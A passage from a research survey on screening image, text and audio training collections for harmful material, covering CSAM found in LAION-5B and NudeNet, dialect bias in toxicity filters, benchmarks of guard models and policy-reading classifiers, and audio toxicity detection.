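Thiel (2023) published the results in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* on 20 December. The team had found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside organisations had validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The other 2,218 may also have been CSAM, since checking them depended on the image still being online and the child's age being clear.

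The true number was probably higher than the team found. About 30% of the links they checked were already dead, and hosts presumably remove child abuse images faster than other images. Thiel told Hendrix that the dead links alone might make the problem 30 to 50% bigger, and that his gut feeling was that the true number was two to five times what the team had found. Early users of the dataset may have trained on images that nobody can now check.

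Before releasing the set, LAION had filtered it by using CLIP to compare each image with a list of forbidden terms. Thiel thought some of the terms were badly chosen. "Underaged", for example, is a legal concept that an image model is unlikely to have learned. He argued that LAION could have removed all the known CSAM if it had worked with a child-safety organisation while collecting the links. "All" is probably too strong, because even perceptual hashes miss some altered copies, but working with such an organisation would certainly have removed a lot.

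A second failure was that images flagged as unsafe were still used for training, which a better detector would not have prevented. Most of the CSAM that Thiel found had scored above 90% on LAION's own measure of unsafe content, so the screening had at least identified the pictures as sexual. But LAION tagged such images and left them in the set, and the developers of early models trained on them.

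LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December, the day before the report came out, and complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist and not from Stanford, which had known for weeks or months. That is a fair complaint about how to handle dangerous material, but 404 Media found messages showing that LAION's leaders had known since 2021 that CSAM might be getting into their datasets.

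LAION removed the suspected CSAM links from the set along with tens of millions of others, to make the suspected links hard to identify. If it had removed only those links, anyone with the old version could have compared it with the new one to get a list of them.

To find the links, LAION compared lists from three partners with exact fingerprints of the images in LAION-5B. Researchers had computed these fingerprints in early 2023 to stop attackers from swapping the image behind a link after the dataset's release.

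| Source of the list | Image fingerprints supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18, including one by web address |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three, counting each link once | | 2,236 |

The first two lists matched at most 1,147 links between them, so at least 1,089 of the 2,236 came only from Thiel's. His list did well because he had been searching this dataset. Still, nearly half of the suspected links matched none of the more than 16 million fingerprints of known material. Resized copies would explain some of the misses, since the comparison was exact and Thiel had used PhotoDNA, which can recognise resized images. Others may be new material, or innocent pictures wrongly suspected of being CSAM.

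LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the number of links to CSAM known to its partners, because many of the links are probably dead. This is true only of unchanged copies, since an altered copy of a known picture would not have matched. Material that no organisation had recorded would not have matched either. LAION therefore goes too far in concluding that the figures refute talk of many thousands of links. But it is right that filters alone are not reliable enough, and that anyone collecting images from the web should get hash lists from expert organisations.

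LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, with 5.5 billion pairs in two versions. For the research version, LAION removed about 65 million pairs in which the image scored above 0.95 for unsafe content and the text contained a suspicious keyword. LAION chose 0.95 because nearly all the matches scored above 0.99. The matches scored so high partly because Thiel had begun his search among high-scoring images, and LAION logged 92 of his samples that scored lower.

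The research-safe version drops images that score above 0.45, which brings the total removed to about 176 million, or 3% of the original. A developer with unpaired images could copy this rule but not the other, which needs text. Without captions to narrow the search, the developer has to discard more lawful images or accept more risk.

LAION could not withdraw the models that others had already trained on its data. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised the cleaned dataset and called for withdrawing "tainted models" that could still produce abusive images. Runway removed one of them, an older version of Stable Diffusion, at about the time LAION released the cleaned dataset.

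### NudeNet and Amazon

How much child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is found in image collections depends on where and how people look. NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers have used to build nudity detectors. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported that about 680 of them were known or suspected CSAM. Some developers had therefore been training safety filters on images that were illegal to possess. The rate, roughly one in a thousand, is some 2,500 times that of suspected links in LAION-5B. CSAM is likely to end up in a collection of sexual images scraped from the web, and NudeNet's purpose may have made its users less suspicious.

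In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Amazon had sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports during 2025 of suspected CSAM found in data it had gathered to train AI. Amazon said it had removed the material before training. It also said it had deliberately set its detection threshold low to avoid missing anything, and expected many of the reports to be false positives. Child-safety officials complained that the reports were nearly useless to the police because Amazon had not said where the material came from.

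ROOST says the national totals reflect how much companies detect and report, not how much abuse there is. The same is true of Amazon's figure, which does not show that the company found hundreds of thousands of abusive images or that its data were worse than anyone else's. A company that screens strictly and reports everything will look worse than one that hardly checks. Amazon's low threshold is reasonable for filtering training data, because deleting an innocent picture does little harm, but passing the same flags on as reports takes up a great deal of investigators' time.

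### What the law allows a developer to test

Possessing CSAM is a crime in most of the world, so developers can't collect examples for a test set, and researchers who suspect that a dataset contains CSAM can't check by looking at the images. Thiel's team never viewed the images. They submitted image addresses to PhotoDNA so that Microsoft's computers fetched the files, ran Thorn's classifier in a temporary cloud environment, and relied on the Canadian Centre to view the images. Before their study, people who worked with LAION-5B had shared stories about what was in it, but almost nobody could count how much CSAM it contained.

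The same laws determine who can build a classifier, since training one takes thousands of examples. OpenAI trained and tested its classifier on material from past cases, through a partnership with NCMEC that controlled access to the data. Developers in Britain can use a police database, and a classifier trained on it might have quite different weaknesses from OpenAI's. A university group without such a partner has to use stand-ins. Creţu and colleagues, for example, tested their filters on pictures of children wearing glasses.

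Testing a finished model raises the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) argues that US law forbids developers to test their models' safeguards with real or simulated CSAM. OpenAI supports a New York bill that would protect companies doing responsible detection work, and its *Child Protection Blueprint* asks states to cover AI-generated material in their laws while encouraging such work. The obstacle is real and also affects independent testers, though companies have an interest in being protected from prosecution.

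The law on AI-generated images is also unsettled. YAC News' *First Amendment protects possession of AI-generated child rape media* (2026) reports that a US federal appeals court held in August that the constitution protects possession of AI-generated child sexual abuse material if no real child appears in it. The judges urged the Supreme Court to change the law. A developer would be rash to base a testing programme on this ruling, because it binds only the courts in one region and doesn't protect possession of images of real children.

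OpenAI's classifier is free, but organisations have to apply and show that they can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. This condition is sensible, but it rules out small research groups that just want to scan a dataset quickly. Outsiders also can't easily compare classifiers. ROOST has begun independent research into the accuracy of CSAM detectors, and says that OpenAI's model card calls for shared benchmarks. Until those exist, developers will have to rely largely on the makers' claims when choosing a tool.

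### Identity documents and faces

Hash matching doesn't help find private material such as passports, because there is no list of hashes to match it against. In 2025, Rachel Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool, DataComp's pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. They examined about 0.1% of it and found thousands of images with personal information, including credit cards, driving licences, passports and birth certificates. They also confirmed that more than 800 job-application documents, such as CVs, belonged to real people. Some of these disclosed disabilities, the results of background checks, or details about the applicant's children.

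To protect privacy, CommonPool's creators used software to detect and blur faces. In a small sample, Hong and colleagues found more than 800 faces that the software had missed, and they estimated that it had missed 102 million in the whole pool, or about one for every 125 images. At this scale, even a good face detector leaves a very large number of people recognisable.

These results come from a paired collection, but most of them should carry over to unpaired images, because the text of a scanned passport, for example, is in the image itself. A screener can extract that text and search it for names, dates of birth and document numbers, much as a text filter would. Deciding what to do with the matches is harder. A CV that a graphic designer posted to attract clients may look no different from one that a recruitment firm exposed by accident. Images of faces may contain no text to search,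 and blurring every face would be a poor choice for a model that has to recognise expressions.

### How Meta chose the images for DINOv2 and DINOv3

Meta built the training sets for its DINO encoders largely by selecting images it wanted, whereas most image screening starts with a whole collection and removes what looks bad. Neither encoder's main training uses captions, so these training sets are the closest large examples of screening for unpaired training. They are also directly relevant because Gupta and colleagues used DINOv2 as the encoder in their image-classification tests.

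For DINOv2, released in 2023, Meta extracted image URLs from a public web crawl and discarded those from unsafe or restricted domains. It then removed near-identical images, filtered out sexual content and blurred identifiable faces, which left 1.2 billion images.

Meta then took several established collections, including ImageNet, photographs of landmarks, and smaller sets on narrow subjects, and converted their images into embeddings. For each image in the larger collections, it used cosine similarity to find the nearest neighbours, usually four, among the 1.2 billion web images. For the smaller collections, it sampled from groups of similar web images. The resulting training set contained 142 million images and took less than two days to assemble on 160 graphics processors.

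This procedure probably excludes a lot of abusive material without recognising it, since few violent or pornographic pictures closely resemble a picture of, say, a cathedral. But Meta designed it to improve the encoder and did not measure its effect on harmful content. It selects images that look like approved ones, regardless of their purpose or their subjects' wishes. For example, ImageNet has a category for nappies, and the nearest neighbours of those pictures on the open web will include pictures of people's babies.

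DINOv3, from 2025, started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. Meta relied on Instagram's own moderation to remove harmful content. That moderation can draw on user reports, which a web scrape lacks, but it enforces a social network's rules, and those allow plenty of images that might be unsuitable for training. A public post also doesn't show that everyone pictured agreed to appear in it or to have their image used to train an encoder.

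Meta then used DINOv2 to sort the images into groups, and those groups into larger groups, through five levels. It sampled evenly across the groups to get 1.689 billion images. Sampling this way keeps the most common subjects, such as selfies and plates of food, from dominating the set. Meta then added a second set, chosen by similarity to approved images as before, and some standard public datasets.

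This balancing procedure keeps about a tenth of the pool overall, but a larger share of a rare group than of a common one. If moderators had missed a small cluster of abusive images, the sampling might keep most of it and so raise its share of the training data. Nobody has reported this happening in DINOv3. A screener could use the same clusters to look for harmful images by inspecting a few from each and discarding any group that looks wrong. Only Meta can do this, however, because it released the encoders' weights but not the images.

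## Screening text collections

Text is the easiest of the three modalities to screen. Searching a page for a word takes far less computing power than examining a photograph, and developers of language models have filtered text for years. Nearly all the results below come from text-only collections. They apply to unpaired training better than most image results do, because the text stays the same when the model also learns from images. However, different pages may be harmful when it does.

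The difficulty is that the same words can serve opposite purposes. Here is an invented paragraph from a health charity's blog:

> My cousin be at the clinic every Tuesday, teaching girls about safe sex. She tells them about her ex, how he hid her phone, told her sister she was crazy and held her wrists till they went purple. Nobody had ever told her that was abuse.

The "be" in the first sentence is a feature of African American English and marks something that happens regularly. Most developers would want to keep this paragraph, but several common filters would delete it. The verdicts below are inferred from how each method works, and those for methods that give a score are guesses.

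### Word lists and source lists

The simplest filter deletes any page that contains a word on a blocklist. C4, a large collection of English web pages from 2019, was filtered with a public list first used to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. The list includes "sex", so this filter deletes the whole page containing the cousin's paragraph.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist had removed 7.6% of the pages, from 395 million down to 365 million, but 21% of the text, from 198 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks) down to 156 billion. The removed pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, against 427 for those that remained. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, whatever it is about.

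The team then grouped 100,000 of the deleted pages by vocabulary. Only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual, and other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics. Of the identity terms the team checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear on deleted pages. In a hand-checked sample of 50 pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual. Most deletions in that small sample were arguably correct, but the list also removed pages about topics such as same-sex marriage.

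The best-known finding is that the blocklist removed 42% of pages that software classed as African American English and 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it classed as white-aligned English.

Later work makes the 42% harder to interpret. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers of African American English to read C4 pages that the same software had classified as that dialect. The readers found recognisable features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms or rappers' names, and between 12% and 15% of all pages in the class overlapped with hip-hop lyrics. The paper's counts imply a removal rate of 37%, so the disparity remains, but some of it comes from the swear-word list removing song lyrics. The removal rate for ordinary writing in the dialect could be considerably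 lower.

A source list screens text by its web address rather than its wording. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes one called UT1, which schools use to control internet access. It has about 3.7 million entries for adult material, and its maintainer updates it two or three times a week. It covers individual pages as well as whole sites, so a developer can block part of a social network. Text from a charity's site passes unless someone has listed the site as adult by mistake.

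Some developers instead start from sources they trust. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models in *What Are They Filtering Out?* and found that early models were trained on little besides Wikipedia and books. The OpenWebText collection took pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. Both approaches would probably leave out a small charity's blog.

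Other developers train a classifier to keep pages that resemble trusted ones, hoping that this will also remove harmful text. When Stranisci and Hardmeier tested two such filters on web sentences about named people, both removed fewer of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful than deleting the same number of sentences at random would have. A filter modelled on Wikipedia removed 15% of all sentences but less than 10% of the flagged ones, and one modelled on OpenWebText removed 45% of all sentences but only 31% of the flagged ones.

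### Toxicity classifiers and dialect

A toxicity classifier scores how abusive a text seems. It takes more computation than a word list but uses the context around each word, so it may give "safe sex" a low score. It could still give the cousin's paragraph a high score because of the word "crazy" or the dialect.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators labelled fewer tweets offensive when Sap's team told them each tweet's likely dialect, so some of the bias came from the people who had labelled the training data.

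Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, still scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic on average as standard American English, and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". These ratios of averages don't show how much text a filter would delete, though. For example, a filter with any sensible cut-off would keep both a text that scored 0.01 and one that scored 0.018.

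Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on web pages. Thirteen of them rated pages in African American English as less worth keeping than pages in white mainstream English. The two sets of pages also differed in subject and length, so dialect may not explain the whole gap. In a second test, 11 of the filters favoured transcripts of everyday conversation in the dialect over tweets and lyrics. This is some evidence that the filters don't penalise the dialect itself, but such transcripts are scarce on the web.

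Different classifiers also flag different text as toxic. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that profanity-check, which developers used on the Pile collection, flagged only 36% of the sentences flagged by the classifier used on the Dolma collection. Both removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, as did C4's word list, which removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Sentences about pornographic actresses accounted for a large part of this, so the filters were partly working as intended, but the remaining text mentions fewer women.

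Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a moderation company, ran five systems on HateCheck, a public set of test sentences. It includes harmless sentences that look like hate, such as "We fought hard for queer rights", and hateful ones without slurs or swearing. Three of the systems are guard models, language models trained to spot unsafe requests to chatbots. These are the English results:

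| System | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Hate without slurs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Word list (HurtLex) | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion weights | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion weights | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion weights | 60.7% | 0.7% |

These sentences are deliberately hard to classify, and none of the systems would flag a quarter of ordinary web text. The guard models were also used for a task they weren't built for. Even so, the toxicity classifier was barely better than chance at ranking hateful sentences above harmless ones that resemble them.

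The larger Qwen3Guard model did better than the smaller one on both measures, but not in every language. On Hindi written in Latin letters, as people often type it, the larger model missed 77.1% of the hate without slurs. The word list flagged nothing, so it missed all of this hate but would look perfectly fair to anyone who counted only wrong flags.

### Telling harmful pages from pages about harm

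The meaning of a sentence about suicide methods depends on whether it appears in a prevention guide or on a forum that encourages suicide. Mendu and colleagues therefore classify whole pages, labelling each one safe, topical or toxic in each of five categories: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as misinformation), sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. A filter that deletes only toxic pages would remove a pro-anorexia community but keep clinical advice on eating disorders, which is topical.

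The team used its GPT-4o prompt to label a million pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer filtered collection. Each table cell gives the share of pages labeled toxic, then the share labeled topical.

| Category | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2% / 1.2% | 0.3% / 2.8% | 0.3% / 3.5% |
| Ideological harm | 0.2% / 0.7% | 0.5% / 1.6% | 0.6% / 2.1% |
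| Sexual content | 2.2% / 0.5% | 0.5% / 0.5% | 0.9% / 1.4% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% / 0.6% | 0.7% / 1.2% | 0.9% / 2.4% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% / 0.4% | 0.4% / 0.7% | 1.6% / 1.3% |
| Any category | 4.1% / 3.4% | 2.1% / 6.8% | 3.9% / 10.6% |

C4's share of toxic sexual pages is less than a quarter of Common Crawl's, as expected from a blocklist full of sexual words. Its shares of toxic pages on hate and misinformation are slightly higher than Common Crawl's. C4 also went through other filters, so the blocklist may not account for all of these differences, but there is no sign that it reduced hateful content.

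Topical pages outnumber toxic ones by about three to one in both filtered collections, so a filter that couldn't distinguish them would delete roughly three useful pages for every harmful one. A model trained on the remaining text would lose much of what it could have learned about medicine, crime and prejudice.

HarmFormer is a small model trained to imitate GPT-4o's labelling with the prompt, because labelling a whole web crawl with GPT-4o itself would be very expensive. It has 149 million weights and was trained on 253,000 labelled pages. It has a separate output for each of the five categories, which classifies the page as safe, topical or toxic.

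HarmFormer accepts up to 1,024 tokens at a time, while most older classifiers accept 512 or fewer. The extra length raised recall on toxic pages only slightly, from 79% to 81%. Many of the long pages that C4's blocklist deleted would still exceed the limit.

HarmFormer's recall also varies widely by category. It found 88% of toxic sexual pages but only 44% of toxic pages on hate and violence. Those figures measure agreement with the GPT-4o prompt, which in a separate test found 79% of the pages that human experts had identified as toxic. Measured against the experts' labels, HarmFormer's recall could be well below 81%, although a model trained on noisy labels is sometimes more accurate than the labels.

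### Dedicated classifiers and models that read a policy

HarmFormer applies one fixed definition of harm, whereas a policy-reading model follows whatever written policy the developer supplies, as vision-language models can when they screen images. The best-known open example for text is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in 2025 in two sizes, with roughly 20 billion and 120 billion weights. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), which presents a smaller model of this kind, compares eleven other moderation tools and finds only three designed to take a policy as input.

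Whether such a model keeps the cousin's paragraph depends on the developer's instructions. It should keep the paragraph under a policy against promoting abuse, but it might not under a policy against any discussion of sex that involves minors, because the "girls" at the clinic could be 15.

Published comparisons mostly use F1, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

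F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A detector that flags everything in a collection that is 2% toxic has perfect recall but only 2% precision, so its F1 is about 4%.

Two teams have published F1 scores on the same public test set, which OpenAI released with a 2022 paper. Mendu and colleagues tested the first five entries below. The rest come from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), which doesn't give precision and recall separately.

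| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Llama Guard 3, own categories | 56% | 81% | 66% |
| Llama Guard 3, given definitions and examples | 64% | 78% | 70% |
| HarmFormer | 64% | 84% | 73% |
| GPT-4o with the Mendu prompt | 72% | 91% | 80% |
| gpt-5-thinking with a policy | – | – | 79.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, either size | – | – | 82.9% |

Perspective and Llama Guard have the same F1, but Perspective missed 45% of the toxic texts, while Llama Guard missed 19% and wrongly flagged more non-toxic texts. A developer who mainly wants to keep harmful text out of training would choose Llama Guard and accept the loss of more harmless text.

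The models that read a written policy score highest, but the test favoured them. OpenAI labelled the test set and gave its models its own internal policies. HarmFormer was trained on whole web pages under a different definition of harm, while the test consists of short texts. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard got every verdict right only 46.3% of the time when it had to judge a text under several policies at once.

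Dedicated models can be efficient. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a classifier 23 to 90 times smaller than the models it was compared with, and its F1 on chatbot requests was within 1.7 points of the best. In *BELLS-O* (2026), gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 80.7% of harmful sexual chatbot replies, while Qwen3Guard caught all of them on its strict setting, which also counts borderline items as unsafe. But when Sabadin and colleagues counted borderline items as unsafe with the smallest Qwen3Guard, it flagged 78% to 85% of harmless texts that resembled harmful ones in ten languages.

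Dedicated moderation models tend to perform poorly when applying a policy they weren't trained on. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, some with images, using Bluesky's own rules. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Llama Guard 4 scored an F1 of 24% even when given the rules. The general-purpose model it was built from scored 44%, and the best model, Gemini 3.5, scored 60%. But fewer than 30 of the 1,000 posts were harmful, so a few different answers would change the scores noticeably.

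F1, like precision, depends on how common the targets are. Gemini 3.5 scored 92% on posts that Bluesky had flagged, most of which were harmful.

The prompt's wording also affects how much a model flags. Adding Bluesky's detailed rules and exceptions to the prompt roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged. A prompt tuned for one model may also fail on another. With the same prompt, GPT-4o achieved 79% recall on the web pages in Mendu and colleagues' test, while Gemma 2, an open model from Google, achieved only 23%.

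The main drawback of policy readers is that they are slow. Gemma 4, the best open model in the Bluesky test, handled about 49 posts a minute. At that rate, it would take about 14 years to read the 365 million pages in C4. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to decide which content its own policy reader sees. For a training collection, it probably makes more sense to have a policy reader label a few hundred thousand pages and train a small classifier on those labels, as Mendu and colleagues did.

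### Removing passages or single tokens

All these methods can screen parts of a page instead of the whole page. A filter that deletes only sentences with listed words would keep most of the charity's blog. In the cousin's paragraph, though, it would delete the first sentence, which shows that the paragraph is a lesson, and keep the list of things the abuser did.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, went further and removed individual tokens, which in a language model are words or parts of words. One reason to filter individual tokens is that models can learn from short fragments of text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from stray phrases in English pages. Deleting the pages that contained those phrases would also have removed a lot of English.

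Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To label tokens, they used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, and had other language models pick out about 600 related to medicine. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it would cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

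These labels were noisy and slow to produce, so Rathi and Radford used them to train a small classifier that reads the text on both sides of each token. It needs this context because a word such as "virus" can be a medical or a computing term. The classifier's F1 was 89.4% on tokens from educational web pages. A similar classifier for whole documents scored 94.1%, but classifying documents is easier than classifying tokens.

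One study filtered medical tokens in two ways. Masking lets the model read the tokens as context but doesn't train it to predict them, while removal replaces them with a blank marker. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens damaged the model's grasp of biology less than filtering documents did.

Token filtering probably suits dangerous instructions better than abuse, because the name of a nerve agent's ingredient carries information by itself, while a hateful sentence can consist entirely of ordinary words. Masking also requires a model that learns by predicting tokens. The labelled version of the Unpaired Multimodal Learner instead predicts one class for a whole sentence, so a developer would have to use removal.

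### Text chosen to help an image or audio model

The tools in this section are mostly meant to stop language models from producing harmful text. When text is used only to improve an image model, different passages may matter. The following argument is based on how the training works, not on measured results.

A developer who uses unpaired text to improve an image model will favour text that describes things that can be seen. Off-topic text barely improved the image models that Gupta and colleagues trained. If the same is true of harmful text, a page of insults that describes nothing visible should have little effect on an image model, while a calm, detailed description of a killing could have more. For an audio model, the equivalent would be a detailed description of screams or gunfire.

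The clearest thing a camera could record in the cousin's paragraph is a man holding a woman's wrists until they turn purple. A blocklist instead flags the word "sex", and a toxicity classifier may flag "crazy" or the dialect. Mendu and colleagues' taxonomy sorts text by the writer's purpose, which makes little difference to what a scene looks like. A news report of a massacre and a boast about it may describe the same bodies in the same street, yet the taxonomy would keep the report.

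Tone could still matter in a system built around an entire language model, where even off-topic text may have an effect. Politely worded stereotypes are a risk in either design. For example, a sentence about what a typical burglar looks like can link crime with an ethnic group without using rude words.

A policy-reading model suits this job well because the developer can ask it to flag any passage that describes an injury or a sexual act in enough detail to picture. The workload may also be manageable, since a text collection that only supports an image model can be much smaller than one a language model needs. At 49 items a minute, a million short descriptions would take about two weeks.

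Text helps most with subjects that have few images, so deleting everything doubtful can do harm even though the text is only an aid. If a blocklist removes most descriptions of gay couples, the model loses help with photographs of their weddings, and any offensive descriptions the blocklist misses make up a larger share of what is left.

### Generated text as a substitute

Instead of using web text, a developer could have a language model write the descriptions, as Gupta and colleagues did with GPT-3 for some of their tests. Generated text stays on topic and contains no stolen medical records if the model hasn't memorised any. The developer can also generate as much of it as they can pay for.

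Text collections still need screening. Mendu and colleagues gave six open language models the beginnings of passages from web pages to continue. When the beginning was harmless, the continuation was toxic 9.6% of the time. These models had no safety training, and the team had cut the passages at the points most likely to provoke toxic text, so a current chatbot asked to describe birds would produce toxic text far less often.

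Generated text is more likely to contain mistakes than abusive language. If the generator has learned from a bad foraging guide that a death cap is edible, it can repeat the error in a thousand fluent descriptions, none of which a toxicity filter would catch. It can also repeat stereotypes. For example, it may describe nearly all nurses as women, a pattern that is easier to detect by counting across descriptions than by reading them one at a time.

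Generated text can also misrepresent how people write. Native speakers who read C4 pages for Deas and colleagues thought that 51% of the pages with features of African American English were probably not written by a native speaker, and that most of those were not written by a human. Some of these guesses will have been wrong, since readers in an earlier study had similar doubts about 21% of human-written texts.

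Web text also contains machine-written text. Dodge and colleagues found that the largest single source in C4, Google's patent site, includes patents that software had translated into English. A developer who uses generated descriptions at least knows which model wrote them and can change the instructions and regenerate them.

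## Screening audio collections

Suppose someone who is being harassed posts a voicemail online, and a web scraper collects it. In the recording, a man says slowly and quietly, "It would be a shame if something happened to your family," while a dog barks and a radio plays a hit song. The barking is a harmless non-speech sound, but a screener could object to the man's words, his tone, the copyrighted music, or the presence of a voice that his friends would recognise.

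Most audio screening examines only the words. The results below come mainly from collections of short speech clips. The detectors need no image or human-written caption, so their results should carry over fairly well to unpaired training, but a raw web scrape contains longer and noisier recordings.

### Transcribing speech and filtering the text

Usually, software finds the parts of a recording that contain speech, a speech-recognition model transcribes them, and a text filter screens the transcript. Everything in the transcript comes from the recording or from software errors, so it cannot serve as an independent check the way a caption can.

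*ToxicTone* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used this method to find candidates for a dataset of toxic Mandarin speech. The team separated the speakers in web recordings, transcribed the speech, cut it into clips of 2 to 10 seconds, and kept those whose transcripts scored above 0.75 on a toxicity classifier. This reduced about 770,000 clips to 52,000, including a few hundred picked out by a list of sexual words. Native speakers then listened to the clips and labelled only 32% of them toxic. The filter's recall is unknown because the team didn't label the roughly 718,000 clips it discarded.

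Some screening failures begin with transcription errors. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of speech by people in pain, reports an average of about 8 errors per 100 words, ranging from 5 on the cleanest audio to 24 on the poorest. A filter can still catch a wholly abusive paragraph despite many errors, but one misheard word can hide a single slur. The study compared each transcript with the most typical transcript of the same sentence, so it would not have counted a mistake that the software made nearly every time.

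Speech-recognition models also invent text. *Sound Check* (Agnew, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that this happens in about 1% of transcriptions. A filter that relies on the transcripts could delete a harmless recording because of an invented threat, or keep an abusive one because of an invented pleasantry.

Language coverage is a bigger problem, because both the speech recogniser and the text filter have to support each language. *MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024), a Meta study, tested filters on speech in 30 languages. The best text classifier covered only seven. A word list covered all 30, but on average it found 35% of the toxic clips, with a precision of 17%, and it found none in Mandarin, Urdu or Bengali. Luo and colleagues used the same list on their own Mandarin clips and found 44% of the toxic ones, so the Mandarin result in *MuTox* may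 reflect how Meta's software wrote or divided the Chinese text more than any gap in the list.

Accents and speech impediments can also cause transcription errors, so a filter may work worse for some speakers, even in languages it supports. Māori critics have accused OpenAI of training its Whisper speech-recognition model on recordings of te reo Māori without permission, and say it transcribes the language incorrectly.

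### What a transcript leaves out

Costa-jussà and colleagues gave their annotators the sentence in the voicemail as an example of a veiled threat, though an insurance salesman could say it and mean it kindly. They asked the annotators to record whether a clip's toxicity came from particular words or from something else, such as a raised voice, an aggressive tone or a threat. Sarcasm is also hard to detect from words alone, since "you are a genius" reads as praise in a transcript.

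*Refusal Is Not Robustness* measures how much information a transcript can lose, though it studies pain and not abuse. It compared a classifier that used 15 simple measurements of the sound, such as pitch and loudness, with one that used the transcript. Both were scored by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random clip with pain above a random clip without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The sound classifier scored 0.62, which is still poor, and the transcript classifier scored 0.49, which means the transcript gave it no usable sign of pain.

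Some harmful audio has no words to transcribe. *Beyond Content* (Ba, Yi and colleagues, 2026) points out that moaning can convey explicit sexual content and get past a text-based filter. Screams or gunfire would get past it too. This gap is serious in unpaired training because the filter checks a transcript that the model may never see, while the audio encoder learns from the sound.

### Classifiers that work on the sound itself

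A direct audio classifier scores a recording without transcribing it first. The MuTox classifier is a small network built on SONAR, a pair of encoders that map speech and text into one shared space. It can score either a recording or its transcript, which allows a direct comparison of the two approaches. Meta's team trained and tested it on a new dataset with 20,000 clips each in English and Spanish and 4,000 in each of 28 other languages.

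The classifier mostly found more toxic clips from transcripts than from sound. With precision held at about 40%, it found 67% of the toxic English clips from transcripts and 23% from sound. In Spanish, the figures were 74% and 32%. Averaged over all 30 languages, with lower precision in most of them, the gap was smaller, at 58% and 48%. Sound did much better in Dutch, at 84% against 52% for transcripts, and the paper suggests that transcription quality varies between languages.

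However, the test favours transcripts because the team chose many of its clips with text filters. A threat made in polite words was unlikely to enter the dataset. Costa-jussà and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

Luo and colleagues chose their clips in much the same way, but sound worked slightly better than transcripts for classifying them. Their best classifier using one sound encoder found 62.5% of toxic clips with 59.4% precision, compared with 59.1% and 56.0% for the best using only the transcript. Combining sound, transcript and a third encoder trained to recognise emotion raised recall to 63.5% and precision to 64.9%. The selection hurts text classifiers as well as helping them, because a text filter had already wrongly flagged the transcripts of nearly all the harmless test clips. The MuTox classifier, which hadn't been trained on these clips, found only 21.7% of the toxic ones.

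Ba and colleagues built ToxiAlert-Bench to include clips that text-based selection misses. Of its 32,561 English clips, 6,728 are toxic only in their tone or other non-verbal sound. To get enough of these, they used GPT-4o to write harmless sentences and a speech generator to voice them as characters likely to sound menacing, sarcastic or sexual. About 39% of the whole dataset is synthetic.

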